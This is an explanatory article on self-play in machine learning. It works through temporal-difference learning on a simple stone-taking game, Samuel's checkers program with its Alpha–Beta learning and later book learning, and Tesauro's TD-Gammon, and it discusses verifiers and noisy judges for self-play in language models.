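# Self-play in machine learning, from Samuel's checkers program to AlphaZero and beyond games

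## What self-play is and where its information comes from

Self-play trains a computer program by having it compete against itself. The opponent may be an exact copy, an earlier version, or a second program that trains alongside the first, and the program learns from the results of the games. Samuel's checkers program used the method in the 1950s, and AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used it to become stronger than any human at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. More recently, researchers have tried to apply the idea to language models, with one copy setting problems and another trying to solve them.

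The term "self-play" has no official definition. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. This description fits two-player games well but is less clear for single-player tasks. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that apply game-style search to other problems, found no accepted definition for such tasks. Some researchers turn a single-player task into a contest by scoring the program against an earlier version of itself, while others use the term for systems that seem to have no such contest. Self-play differs from a program rewriting its own code, because the learning changes numbers inside the program and leaves the code as the programmers wrote it.

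A zero-sum game is one in which whatever one side gains the other loses, as in chess, Go and checkers. A policy is a rule or network that gives the probability of each possible move in a position. Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. Chess has too many lines of play for a program to search them all to the end, though doing so would in principle solve the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on programs that learn from rewards, gives about 35 legal moves per position and about 80 moves per game, and 35 to the 80th power has 124 digits. The program therefore has to stop partway and judge the position it has reached (Hsu, 2025, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*). The formula or network that does the judging is the evaluation function. The number it gives a position is that position's value, usually an estimate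 of the chance of winning from there.

### A game with six stones

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of six, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A position is the number of stones left, and its value is the estimated chance of winning for the player who must move. Before play starts, only the value of zero stones is certain. It is 0, because the opponent has just taken the last stone and won. A program that knows nothing else can start every other position at 0.5, as Sutton and Barto do in their tic-tac-toe example.

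The program plays both sides. At each turn it looks up the value of the position that each move would leave to the opponent, and it picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off, choosing either one in a tie. Because the game is zero-sum, the two players' chances of winning add up to 1, so a move that leaves the opponent at 0.3 is worth 0.7. After moving, the program shifts the value of the position it has just left halfway toward what the move was worth:

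new value = old value + ½ × [(1 − value of the next position) − old value]

This is Sutton and Barto's rule for tic-tac-toe, except for the "1 −", which accounts for the change of player. They call it temporal-difference learning because each correction comes from the difference between estimates at two successive moments. In practice the fraction is usually much smaller than ½.

Suppose the first game runs from six stones to five, then three, then two, then none. The first three moves change no values, because every position involved is still valued at 0.5. At two stones, taking both leaves the opponent with zero stones, a position worth 0. The move is therefore worth 1, and the value of two stones rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the only change from the first game. The second game happens to end from one stone, and that value also rises to 0.75. In the third game, both moves from three stones leave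 the opponent at 0.75, so the value of three falls to 0.375. The value of four rises in the fourth game, because a player with four stones can now leave the opponent with three. The value of five rises in the fifth game, and the value of six, the starting position, first changes in the sixth.

| Stones left | Before play | After game 1 | After game 3 | After game 6 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
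| 0 (game over) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0 |

With a taller pile the pattern continues: 9, 12 and every other multiple of three become worth 0 to the player who must move. It is easy to check by hand. From three stones, whatever you take, the opponent takes the rest. From six, whatever you take, the opponent brings the pile down to three. (In larger games a program that always plays its favourite move may never visit the positions that would correct it, which is why Sutton and Barto have theirs play a random move now and then.)

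The strategy in the finished table is to always leave a multiple of three. This is the minimax strategy, the one with the best worst-case result, so no opponent can exploit it. It isn't always the best way to beat a particular opponent. Against a beginner who always takes two, a player facing six stones should take two, because the beginner then takes two more and leaves the last two for the player. Taking one loses, because the beginner then takes two and leaves three. Both moves have a minimax value of 0 because the calculation assumes a perfect reply.

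### The same game with no winner

If we remove only the rule that whoever takes the last stone wins, the players still alternate and the game still stops when the stones run out, but nothing decides who won. The position with zero stones left no longer has a certain value, so it starts at 0.5 like the rest. Every move leaves the opponent in a position valued at 0.5, so every move is worth 0.5. The position the player moved from already has that value, so the correction is zero. It stays zero however many games the program plays, and the program keeps picking moves at random.

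The update rule can't detect any fault in that table, because it requires only that each value agree with the values one move further on, and a table full of 0.5s meets that requirement. The correct table also meets it, as does a table with 0 at one, four and seven stones and 1 at the positions in between, which is the right answer to the opposite game, where whoever takes the last stone loses. Samuel knew that his checkers program could also settle on values that were consistent but wrong.

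A program can generate as many games against itself as computer time allows, but none of them will show that taking the last stone is good. In the first version of the game, a single number recorded that fact, the 0 at the top of the table. Everything else in the table follows from that number and the rules about legal moves. Sutton and Barto make the general point that "Without rewards there could be no values", where a reward is the number a learner receives from outside itself when something good or bad happens. In a board game, the only reward is normally the outcome at the end.

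### Why a program of equal strength is a good opponent

The outcome of a game carries the information, but how much it carries depends on the opponent. Suppose a beginner who moves at random plays a perfect player with 31 stones. The beginner goes first and can win, but only by leaving 30 stones, then 27, then 24, and so on down to three. That takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the chance of making them all is 1 in 1,024. After a single mistake, the perfect player always wins. The beginner therefore loses nearly every game, and it can learn almost nothing from a long run of losses about which of its moves were good. An opponent who is far too weak causes the opposite problem, since a strong player wins whatever it does.

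Two beginners playing each other don't have this problem. Exactly one of them wins each game, often because the other blundered near the end, where a blunder is easiest to learn from. As each player improves, so does its opponent. OpenAI, which trained simulated robots to wrestle and dodge one another, claimed in *Competitive Self Play* that the method keeps the environment "always the right difficulty". Its post *More on Dota 2* (2017), about a program for a team-based video game, says that a program that copies human games can be only as good as the games it copies, while in self-play the games get better as the player does.

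A player that trains only against its current self can become a specialist in beating that one opponent. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of drones that learn to chase down a moving target, describes the two standard difficulties. Players trained by plain self-play are known for forgetting how to beat their past versions. Training against all the past versions prevents this but wastes time on opponents that are too weak or too strong to learn from. The usual compromise is to draw old opponents from a pool and favour the challenging ones.

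Forgetting also makes it harder to tell whether a program is getting stronger. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Only the difference between two players' ratings has meaning, and it predicts the score to expect between them. Equal ratings predict an even score, and a 200-point lead predicts about three points out of every four. If a program's rating comes entirely from games against its own earlier versions, it measures how well the program plays against those versions, but not how well it would play against other opponents.

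### What "durable" means

People who admire self-play often call it durable, meaning that one method kept producing stronger programs across six decades of hardware, from the IBM machines of the 1950s to the specialised chips of the late 2010s. Sutton and Barto trace AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, and TD-Gammon back to Samuel's checkers player. Sutton (2019) offers a reason for this long run in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that over 70 years the methods that won were those that kept improving as computation got cheaper, and that the two that seem to do so without limit are search and learning. Self-play is one of these methods because it turns computer time into training games.

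Learning has not always been the winning method. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, and Sutton concedes that learning played no big part in it. Michael Nielsen, in a reply to Sutton's essay, adds that Deep Blue was also a triumph of expert chess knowledge, and he objects to Sutton's word "ultimately". A method that is best in the long run can still lose for decades. The basic method of self-play has survived while nearly everything around it changed, and faster hardware was only part of that change. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the robotics researcher Eric Jang estimates that a few thousand dollars of rented computing now buys what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. He credits programming help from language models, and also KataGo, an open-source Go program of 2020 that cut the computation needed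 to produce a very strong player by a factor of 40.

### A hypothesis to test

The stone game suggests that self-play succeeds only where the rules are fixed and the outcome is easy to check, and many researchers believe some version of this. The idea is about as old as the method. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) listed what an activity should have if one wants to study learning on it, including a definite goal and definite, known rules. He wrote that games have such rules but many economically important problems do not. He thought a program might in principle work out the rules as part of its learning, but preferred to leave that complication until later.

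Even a board game's rules may need some work before a computer can easily check the outcome. Human Go players end a game by agreeing that it is over and which stones are dead, and if they disagree they play on. A computer can't score a game by consensus, so Go programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, an unambiguous version that lets a short procedure count the final position. In many other fields, nobody has written rules this precise for judging an outcome.

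Fixed rules and a clear outcome are not always enough for self-play, either. The television quiz *Jeopardy!* has both, but the team behind IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz in 2011, used models of human contestants to train the system's strategy for deciding how much to bet on certain questions. Sutton and Barto explain that Watson was so unlike any human contestant that games between two Watsons would have explored situations that hardly arise against people. Players also can't see how confident their opponents are, and two copies would have the same strengths and gaps. The hypothesis is therefore most defensible as a claim that self-play needs fixed rules and a clear outcome, which leaves open what else it might need.

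Current research on language models gives some support to the idea that self-play depends on a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed self-play studies and found them concentrated in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a verifier is available. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), which trained a model to write programs together with machine-checkable proofs that they work, describes earlier successes as largely confined to domains with trivial or limited verifiers. But researchers go where checking is easy, so the shortage of successes elsewhere may reflect a shortage of attempts.

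The outcome check can be noisy, provided it is right more often than wrong and its mistakes are random. In the stones game, if an unreliable referee names the correct winner 70% of the time at random, the table settles at 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0, and the best move in every position stays the same. The program learns more slowly, but it learns the right game. If the referee is right only 40% of the time, the program learns the opposite game, in which taking the last stone loses. Randomness is the harder condition to meet when the referee is a language model, because its mistakes tend to have a pattern that a learner can exploit. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 cases where length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. Without a written marking guide, the models' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, so some did worse than chance. With a guide,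 it rose to between 0.64 and 0.84.

Those last figures leave open the possibility that self-play can work without a strict verifier, and *SCOPE* (2026) claims to have achieved this. It jointly trains one policy to write open-ended tasks and another to solve them, without human-curated data, and reports gains that transfer. If judges who played no part in the training also find the answers better, the hypothesis is too strong as stated and would need a looser condition than "cheap to check", such as a judge that is right often enough and hard to fool.

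## Samuel's checkers program, 1955 to 1967

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in 1952, and by 1955 he had a version that learned. It improved quickly at first, then stopped well short of the best human players. Checkers has fixed rules, and a computer can easily tell who has won, but self-play needed more than that. The program may have stopped improving partly because it made very little use of the result of a game.

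Samuel worked on a game because a problem from real life would have brought too many complications of detail, and he preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules left him freer to concentrate on learning. His 1959 paper lists five conditions for a suitable activity:

- No known procedure can settle it by calculation. Samuel estimated that a complete exploration of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. At three choices per billionth of a second, that would take 10²¹ centuries.
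- It has a definite goal, and also at least one intermediate goal that helps toward it. In checkers the goal is to leave the opponent unable to move, and the intermediate goal is to have more pieces. The programmer has to know at least that more pieces are better rather than worse.
- Its rules are definite, and preferably known.
- People already know enough about it to test the program's progress.
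- Many people are familiar with it, so that they can follow what the program does. Samuel added that games against human opponents gave the study some spice.

The list does not require the program to learn from whether it won. Samuel's program learned mainly from the intermediate goal.

### How the program chose a move

The program judged a position with a weighted sum, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

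score = piece advantage + (weight 1 × term 1) + (weight 2 × term 2) + …

The piece advantage compares the value of the two sides' pieces, with a king worth 1.5 times as much as an ordinary man. Each of the other terms measures one property of the position. GUARD, for example, is +1 if the program controls its back row and the opponent does not, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. Another term counts the squares a player could move to. The weights, which may be negative, set how much each property matters.

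Samuel drew up the list of terms himself, with advice from some of the world's best checkers players. In his second paper on the program (1967), he admitted that he was not a very good player and complained that the experts could not put their knowledge into words.

Before choosing a move, the program looked ahead through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies. The 1959 program normally searched at least three plies, where a ply is a single move by one side. It searched further when a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading. It used the formula to score the positions at the end of the search, then worked backward, assuming that it would always choose the highest score and that the opponent would always choose the lowest. The score that reaches the current position this way is called the backed-up score.

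Much of this work is unnecessary, and a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids it. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* explains the shortcut with an example in which each position offers three moves and the search runs four plies deep. At one point in the search, the program considers the first of its three moves. The opponent has three replies, leading to scores of 2, 9 and 3. The opponent would choose the reply that leads to 2, so the move is worth 2.

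The program then considers its second move and can stop after examining the first reply, which leads to a score of 1. The remaining replies might make the move worse, but they cannot raise its score above 1, because the opponent can always choose the first reply. The third move fails in the same way, with a first reply that leads to −1. The program has compared three moves by scoring five final positions instead of nine. Over the whole search, it scores 17 of 81 positions and makes the same choice as a full search would.

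Pruning saves more work as the search gets deeper, and it saves the most when the program examines the best moves first. Samuel calculated that with eight moves per position and perfect ordering, the program could look about ten plies ahead by scoring 66,000 positions in about five minutes. Without pruning, the same search would need about a billion positions and more than 1,000 hours. Real checkers positions offer fewer moves, because captures are compulsory. Samuel estimated an average of about six, which pruning cut to an effective four, and to 2.6 with the best ordering he had found. To order the moves, the program ran a short preliminary search and sorted them by its results.

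Samuel also let the program drop some unpromising moves entirely, which speeds up the search further but can cause mistakes. A player may give up a piece now to win one back several moves later, and a short search reaches only the loss. Samuel tried several remedies and discarded most of them as too slow.

### Rote learning

Samuel gave the program two methods of learning. The simpler one, rote learning, stored positions from play with their backed-up scores. If a stored position later appeared at the end of a new search, the program used the stored score instead of applying the polynomial. When that score had itself come from a three-ply search, a new three-ply search had an effective depth of six plies along that line. Saving scores from the new search increased the effective depth of later searches further.

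Samuel's program could have trouble finishing games it was already winning. Two kings almost always beat one king, so once the program had stored enough of these endings, every move it considered might lead to a position with a winning score. One move might finish the game while the others wasted time, but the scores did not distinguish between them. To give the program what he called a "sense of direction", Samuel shrank each score slightly whenever the search passed it back by one ply. A nearby win then scored higher than a distant one, and a distant loss scored better than a nearby one, so the program pressed for a win when it was ahead and delayed defeat when it was behind.

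Because storage was limited, the program gave each stored position an age that increased over time, halved the age whenever it used the position again, and deleted positions that became too old. About 53,000 positions remained. The program played good openings and could recognise most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better, and collecting them would have taken far too much machine time.

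### Alpha and Beta

The second method, generalization learning, adjusted the weights in the polynomial instead of saving positions. Samuel first had one program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, which he named Alpha and Beta (the names are unrelated to alpha-beta pruning). Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta used the same weights throughout a game. Each used 16 terms from a list of 38, plus the piece advantage, which neither could change.

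Samuel needed something to correct the weights against, but his only measure of a position was the polynomial he wanted to improve. He relied on the fact that a formula's crudeness matters less the further ahead a program searches. At each turn, Alpha compared the score that the polynomial alone had given the position at its previous turn with the backed-up score of the current position, which drew on a search from one turn later. Samuel called the difference delta.

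If the earlier score was 4 and the later one is 7, delta is +3, which suggests that the earlier score was too low. The terms that raised it should have counted for more, and those that lowered it for less. If GUARD was +1 in the earlier position and had a positive weight, a positive delta is evidence in favour of GUARD and a negative one is evidence against it. Samuel's method was an early form of the temporal-difference learning used in the stone-taking game.

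Alpha used delta to adjust the weights indirectly. For each term, it kept a running record of how often the sign of the term's contribution matched the sign of delta. The program gave the maximum weight to the term with the strongest correlation and set the other weights in proportion, rounding them to powers of two.

The set of terms could change as well. At each of Alpha's moves, the program gave a mark to the term with the weakest correlation. When a term had collected too many marks (usually 32), the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list of 22 unused terms and replaced it with the term at the top. The program could choose among the properties that Samuel had thought of, but it could not create new ones.

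The program used the result of a game only at the end, when a separate part of it decided which player had won, or which was ahead if the game had stopped early. If Alpha came out ahead, Beta received Alpha's current polynomial. If Beta came out ahead, Alpha received a black mark. After a set number of black marks, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel thought of learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many smaller peaks. Small adjustments could leave Alpha stuck on a smaller peak, and this sudden, arbitrary change gave it a chance to get off.

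Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time, though he did not consider himself a good player. Fairly good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable". It played the middle game surprisingly well but openings and endings poorly, the reverse of the version that learned by rote. It then stopped improving, and Samuel blamed the list of terms, which a person had drawn up and the program could not extend.

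### The missing reward

Sutton and Barto suggest another possible cause. Samuel's learning rule had no reward for winning and gave no special treatment to the end of a game, such as the fixed 0 for an empty pile in the stone-taking game. Instead, the fixed weight on piece advantage stood in for winning, because the player with more pieces usually wins.

Samuel understood that the piece advantage defined the task. He wrote that if he reversed its sign, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would get better at it through learning. He hoped that a large fixed weight on piece advantage would keep the program from giving every position the same value. Sutton and Barto note that this makes the outcome less likely but still possible. The adjustable weights might cancel the fixed one. For instance, a player with more pieces usually has more squares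 to move to, so a large negative weight on mobility would offset much of the advantage in pieces.

The method did not guarantee improvement, and Samuel saw the program get worse during long sessions of self-play. He thought it was getting stuck on smaller peaks. Sutton and Barto suggest that the program may instead have settled on scores that were consistent with each other but had little to do with winning. On their reading, setting the largest weight to zero helped because it disrupted that consistency.

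Their criticism needs some qualification, because game results did decide when Beta received Alpha's weights and when Alpha lost its largest one. The program could also recognise a finished game during its search, because Samuel had it test separately for a player unable to move. But a result provided one yes-or-no signal for a whole game, while the adjustments made after every move came from delta. I doubt anyone can now work out how much of the plateau came from the missing reward and how much from the polynomial's terms, but Samuel's later experiments do show that the polynomial had a limit of its own.

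### From self-play to master games

By 1967 Samuel was training the program on games between human masters, a method he called book learning. He stored about 250,000 positions from published games on magnetic tape. Most of the games were draws, and when one side had won, he used only the winner's moves. For each position, the program chose a move, compared it with the master's move and adjusted its evaluation.

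Samuel gave practical reasons for moving from self-play to book games. The program could process 300 to 600 book moves a minute, against about one a minute in actual play. Self-play begins with two weak players, whereas the book games showed excellent play from the start. The master's move also corrected the program directly, so it no longer depended on its earlier method of assigning credit to terms, which Samuel now called unreliable. The drawback was that the program was learning to agree with human players. Samuel accepted that a book move might not be the only good one, or might even be a mistake, and relied on the errors averaging out.

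He also replaced the weighted sum. In a sum, GUARD adds the same amount whatever the rest of the position looks like, although control of the back row may matter more in some positions than in others. Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, suggested an alternative that allows for this, which Samuel called signature tables. Five terms that can each be −1, 0 or +1 have 243 possible combinations, and a table can hold a separate value for each. Samuel's larger versions fed the results of several small tables into further tables.

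To compare the two methods, Samuel counted the available moves that the program rated below the master's move (L) and those it rated equal or higher (H), then calculated (L − H) / (L + H). The result is 1 if the program always rates the master's move above the alternatives and 0 if L and H are equal. Both methods used the same 27 terms.

| Book moves studied | Weighted sum | Signature tables |
|---|---|---|
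| 1,769 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 5,446 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50,294 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 183,877 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

A score of 0.26 means that the program rated about 63% of the alternatives below the master's move, and 0.48 means about 74%. The weighted sum stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, even with master games to learn from. Training with a reward for winning would probably have reached a similar limit eventually, so the missing reward can't fully explain the plateau. The tables helped, but they did not solve the problem Samuel had named in 1959, and he wrote that a program able to generate its own terms was as far off as ever.

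### Matches against people

The program's reputation came mostly from a single game, its 1962 win over Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM described as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an analysis of the game by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led development of the much stronger checkers program Chinook. Schaeffer found that Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966 and had not played in the major tournaments.

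According to Chinook, the game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and allowed the program to make a king. Only one other move would have held the draw. Nine moves later the program made a similar mistake, weakening its own back row and giving Nealey a chance to draw, but he missed it and lost. Samuel had annotated the program's move as a masterstroke that made the win certain, while Schaeffer calls it a terrible blunder. Nealey later praised the program for playing a perfect ending. Schaeffer still considered the game an excellent debut for a young program, though it was poor evidence that a computer could beat a master.

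Nealey won the rematch against the program with one win and five draws. The match was played by mail and lasted more than five months. Samuel's 1967 paper gives the same score and reports that a checkers analyst picked out the program's six worst moves. Samuel had the program replay them with different numbers of terms. Using 20 terms instead of 15 brought no improvement, but using only 10 produced clearly better moves in two of the six cases. He suspected that many weak terms could sometimes outweigh a strong one.

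The program did much worse against the best players, although accounts differ. Samuel says in a footnote to the 1967 paper that the world champion, Walter Hellman, played the program in 1965, winning all four games by mail and drawing one hurried game across the board. Schaeffer dates the match to 1966, when Hellman was defending his title against Derek Oldbury of England. IBM sponsored the championship on condition that both men play the program, and Schaeffer says the program lost all eight games, four to each. Samuel took part in the project and wrote within about two years of the games, which counts in favour of his version, but he does not mention Oldbury and may have left some games out. The program won no games in either account. Samuel also reports that the Pacific Coast champion, K. D. Hanson, had recently beaten current versions on two occasions.

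The 1962 game was still the one people remembered. Popular articles in the 1970s described computers as unbeatable at checkers, and according to the University of Alberta page, researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years because they thought it was solved. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his checkers research proposal, an official asked him whether Samuel hadn't already solved the game thirty years earlier.

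About ten years after he stopped active work on the program, Samuel began a third paper, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), which he subtitled "An Epilogue" and never finished. In it, he wrote that his hopes for the signature tables "were never realized". After a promising start, even players below master level found basic weaknesses in the program and steered it into positions that it played very badly. He could not see how to fix this at the time, and with other work pressing, he gave up.

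The 1967 paper contains an early sign of this trouble. The masters who beat the program had all asked searching questions about how it worked, while good players who failed to win tended to be in awe of it. Training on masters' games was unlikely to expose such weaknesses, because masters rarely play into the kinds of bad position that a determined opponent would aim for. In the earlier self-play, Alpha and Beta had evaluated positions with terms from the same list, so neither could account for a property missing from it.

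Samuel's proposed remedy relied even more on human knowledge. People learn from what experts tell them, as well as from experience and by watching experts, and he now thought it had been a serious mistake to leave out this kind of instruction. Masters had struggled to explain why they chose a move, often because no move was clearly best, so he suggested asking them what was wrong with the moves they rejected. There are usually more bad moves than good ones, and it is often obvious why a move is bad. He wrote that the success of his earlier method, in which the program inferred the weights from large numbers of positions, was "more a triumph of brute speed than an indication of any essential merit".

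## TD-Gammon and the attempts to repeat it

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that began with random moves, trained by playing itself and came close to the level of the best human players. It learned from the real result of each game, which Samuel's rule had left out. Its network also developed some of its own measures of a good position, something Samuel had thought was far off. The same method worked much less well in chess and Go, even though their rules are as fixed and their results as clear as backgammon's. Researchers therefore wanted to know how much of the success came from the method and how much from backgammon.

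### The game and the network

Each backgammon player has 15 pieces on a track of 24 places, called points. The players take turns throwing two dice and move in opposite directions, and the first to take all 15 pieces off the end wins. If a piece stands alone on a point, an opposing piece can land there and send it back to the far end of the board. Two or more pieces on a point are safe and block the opponent from landing there. A player who finishes before the opponent has taken off a single piece wins a gammon, which counts double.

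The dice make deep search impractical in backgammon. Two dice can show 21 different throws, and each throw allows about 20 legal moves, so every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore depends heavily on its evaluation function. Tesauro had already built Neurogammon by training a neural network on expert play, and it won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) explains that he designed TD-Gammon partly to compare a network that taught itself with one that learned from experts.

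A neural network turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. The earliest version of TD-Gammon had 198 inputs. For each colour on each of the 24 points, three inputs showed whether there were exactly one, two or three pieces, and a fourth gave the number beyond three. These accounted for 192 inputs, and the other six represented the pieces waiting to re-enter the board, the pieces already taken off and whose turn it was.

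This described the board without giving advice about good play, although the choice of inputs was not entirely neutral. Sutton and Barto point out that one input marks a single piece, which an opponent can hit, and another marks a point where an opponent cannot land. They say the design drew on little knowledge of backgammon but a good deal of knowledge about neural networks.

The inputs fed a middle layer of up to 40 hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplied every input by a weight, added up the results and squeezed the total into a number between 0 and 1. The output units did the same with the numbers from the hidden units. The squeezing lets the effect of one piece depend on where the others stand; without it, the whole network would reduce to a weighted sum like Samuel's.

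The network's four outputs estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon. The program used the network to evaluate the position after each legal play of the dice, then chose the play with the best expected score for the side moving. It moved for both sides this way, without searching beyond the current move.

### TD(λ)

The stone-taking game used a table, and each correction changed one entry. A network has no entries, so a correction has to change the weights, and each weight affects the estimates for every position. Tesauro used a rule called TD(λ), which Richard Sutton had published in 1988:

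weight change = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Yₜ is the network's estimate for the present position and Yₜ₊₁ its estimate for the next one. The learning rate α sets the step size. Each g is a gradient, the rate at which the estimate for a given position rises as the weight increases. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence of earlier positions fades. When λ is 0, the rule corrects only the latest estimate, as in the stone game. When it is 1, every position counts equally, and the rule amounts to training each estimate directly on the final result.

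Tesauro set α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7. Suppose a simplified network has one output, White's chance of winning, and follow a single weight. Its gradients at the first three positions are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The network gives White a 0.60 chance in the third position and 0.70 in the fourth, so the third estimate now looks too low:

- sum of past gradients = 0.30 + (0.7 × 0.20) + (0.49 × 0.10) = 0.489
- weight change = 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.60) × 0.489 ≈ +0.005

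Black then throws a double six, takes off the last pieces and wins. The game is over, so the actual result, 0, replaces the next estimate. If the gradient at the fourth position is 0.20, the sum becomes 0.20 + (0.7 × 0.489) = 0.542, and the weight changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.70) × 0.542 ≈ −0.038. The unexpected loss moves the weight nearly eight times as far as the earlier correction did, in the opposite direction.

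With λ at 0.7, a position ten moves before the end receives less than 3% of this direct correction. Human backgammon games last 50 to 60 moves, so the result changes the estimates for opening positions mostly indirectly, through the estimates for later positions over many games, as in the stone game.

Nobody had proved that this would work. Tesauro (1992) notes in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that the existing proofs covered only networks without hidden units, and that a program learning from its own play might settle on estimates that were consistent with each other but poor. Samuel had also worried about the second problem. Unlike his program, TD-Gammon had no intermediate goal such as keeping more pieces than the opponent.

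### What the network learned from the raw board

At first the network played at random, and games could run to several thousand moves. Within a few thousand games it learned to hit exposed pieces, avoid leaving its own exposed and build safe points. Subtler play appeared after tens of thousands of games. The largest network, with 40 hidden units, trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

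Tesauro measured the networks' strength in 10,000-game matches against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program typical of commercial backgammon software. For comparison, he trained identical networks to copy the moves a human expert had preferred in more than 15,000 positions. The table's figures for human players are his estimates.

| Player | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Network before training | about 1% |
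| Human beginner | about 40% |
| Best network trained on expert moves, raw board | 59.4% |
| Good intermediate human | about 60% |
| Neurogammon (expert data and hand-made features) | 65% |
| Best self-play network, raw board | 66.2% |
| Self-play network with Neurogammon's features, still training | 71% |
| Human expert | about 75% |

The self-play network also beat the best expert-trained network by 55% to 45% and matched Neurogammon over 10,000 games, even though it had agreed with the expert less often than the expert-trained networks did on a set of test positions. Agreement with an expert is therefore an imperfect measure of strength. The networks trained on expert moves had picked up a blocking style that often led to complicated positions they could not evaluate properly. The self-play network favoured racing and hitting, and Tesauro suggested that a program that learns from experience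 at least learns to handle the situations its own style leads to. However, the expert-trained networks learned from a fixed set of one person's choices, so the comparison leaves open how a network trained on far more games by stronger players would have done.

Boyan (1992) independently confirmed the main result in a master's thesis at Cambridge. Tesauro also found something like Samuel's missing terms in the trained network's weights. Two hidden units had learned measures that he had not put in. One responded mainly to which side was ahead in the race, and the other to signs that an attack would succeed, such as safe points near home and opposing pieces waiting to re-enter.

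With only the raw board as input, TD-Gammon reached a strong intermediate level. The stronger versions needed hand-made features from Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit, and learned by self-play how much each feature mattered. The abstract of *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) reports the two results separately and claims master-level play only for the network with features. The common description of TD-Gammon as a program that reached world class from nothing combines the two results.

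### Matches against experts

The table below follows Sutton and Barto's summary, with search details from their text and from Tesauro. Results are in points, counting gammons and doubled stakes, and a minus sign means the program lost overall.

| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (raw board) | 40 | 200,000 or 300,000 | own move only | level with Neurogammon |
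| 1.0 (with features) | 80 | 300,000 | own move only | −13 in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | two plies | −7 in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | two plies | −1 in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 80 or 160 | 1,500,000 | three plies | +6 in 20 games |

Tesauro says the first version trained on 200,000 games, while Sutton and Barto say 300,000. Sutton and Barto's text lists 160 hidden units for version 3.0, but their table lists 80. The search covered only the four or five moves that initially looked best. For each one, the program averaged over the opponent's possible dice rolls, assuming the opponent would make the reply that looked best. Search affected how the program played but not how it learned.

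The opponents were among the best in the world, including Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel, both former world champions, and, in the last match, Neil Kazaros. The steady improvement is persuasive, but no single result is strong evidence, because a gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points, so a few games can decide a short match. According to Wikipedia's article *TD-Gammon*, the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion in 1998 by only eight points.

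Robertie estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to world-class players, compared with 0.66 for the best commercial program before it. He considered version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought its judgment in unclear positions was much better than his own, but that he could still outplay it in technical positions that reward calculation. The program did not learn when to double the stakes, so Tesauro added a formula from the 1970s to make those decisions from the network's estimates.

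A rollout is a better test than a match. A computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and counts the results. Experts came to trust rollouts even when mediocre programs ran them, because the real results of the games correct much of the program's misjudgment. Sutton and Barto report that in Tesauro's later rollout analysis, version 3.1 had a large advantage over top humans in moving pieces and a slight one in doubling.

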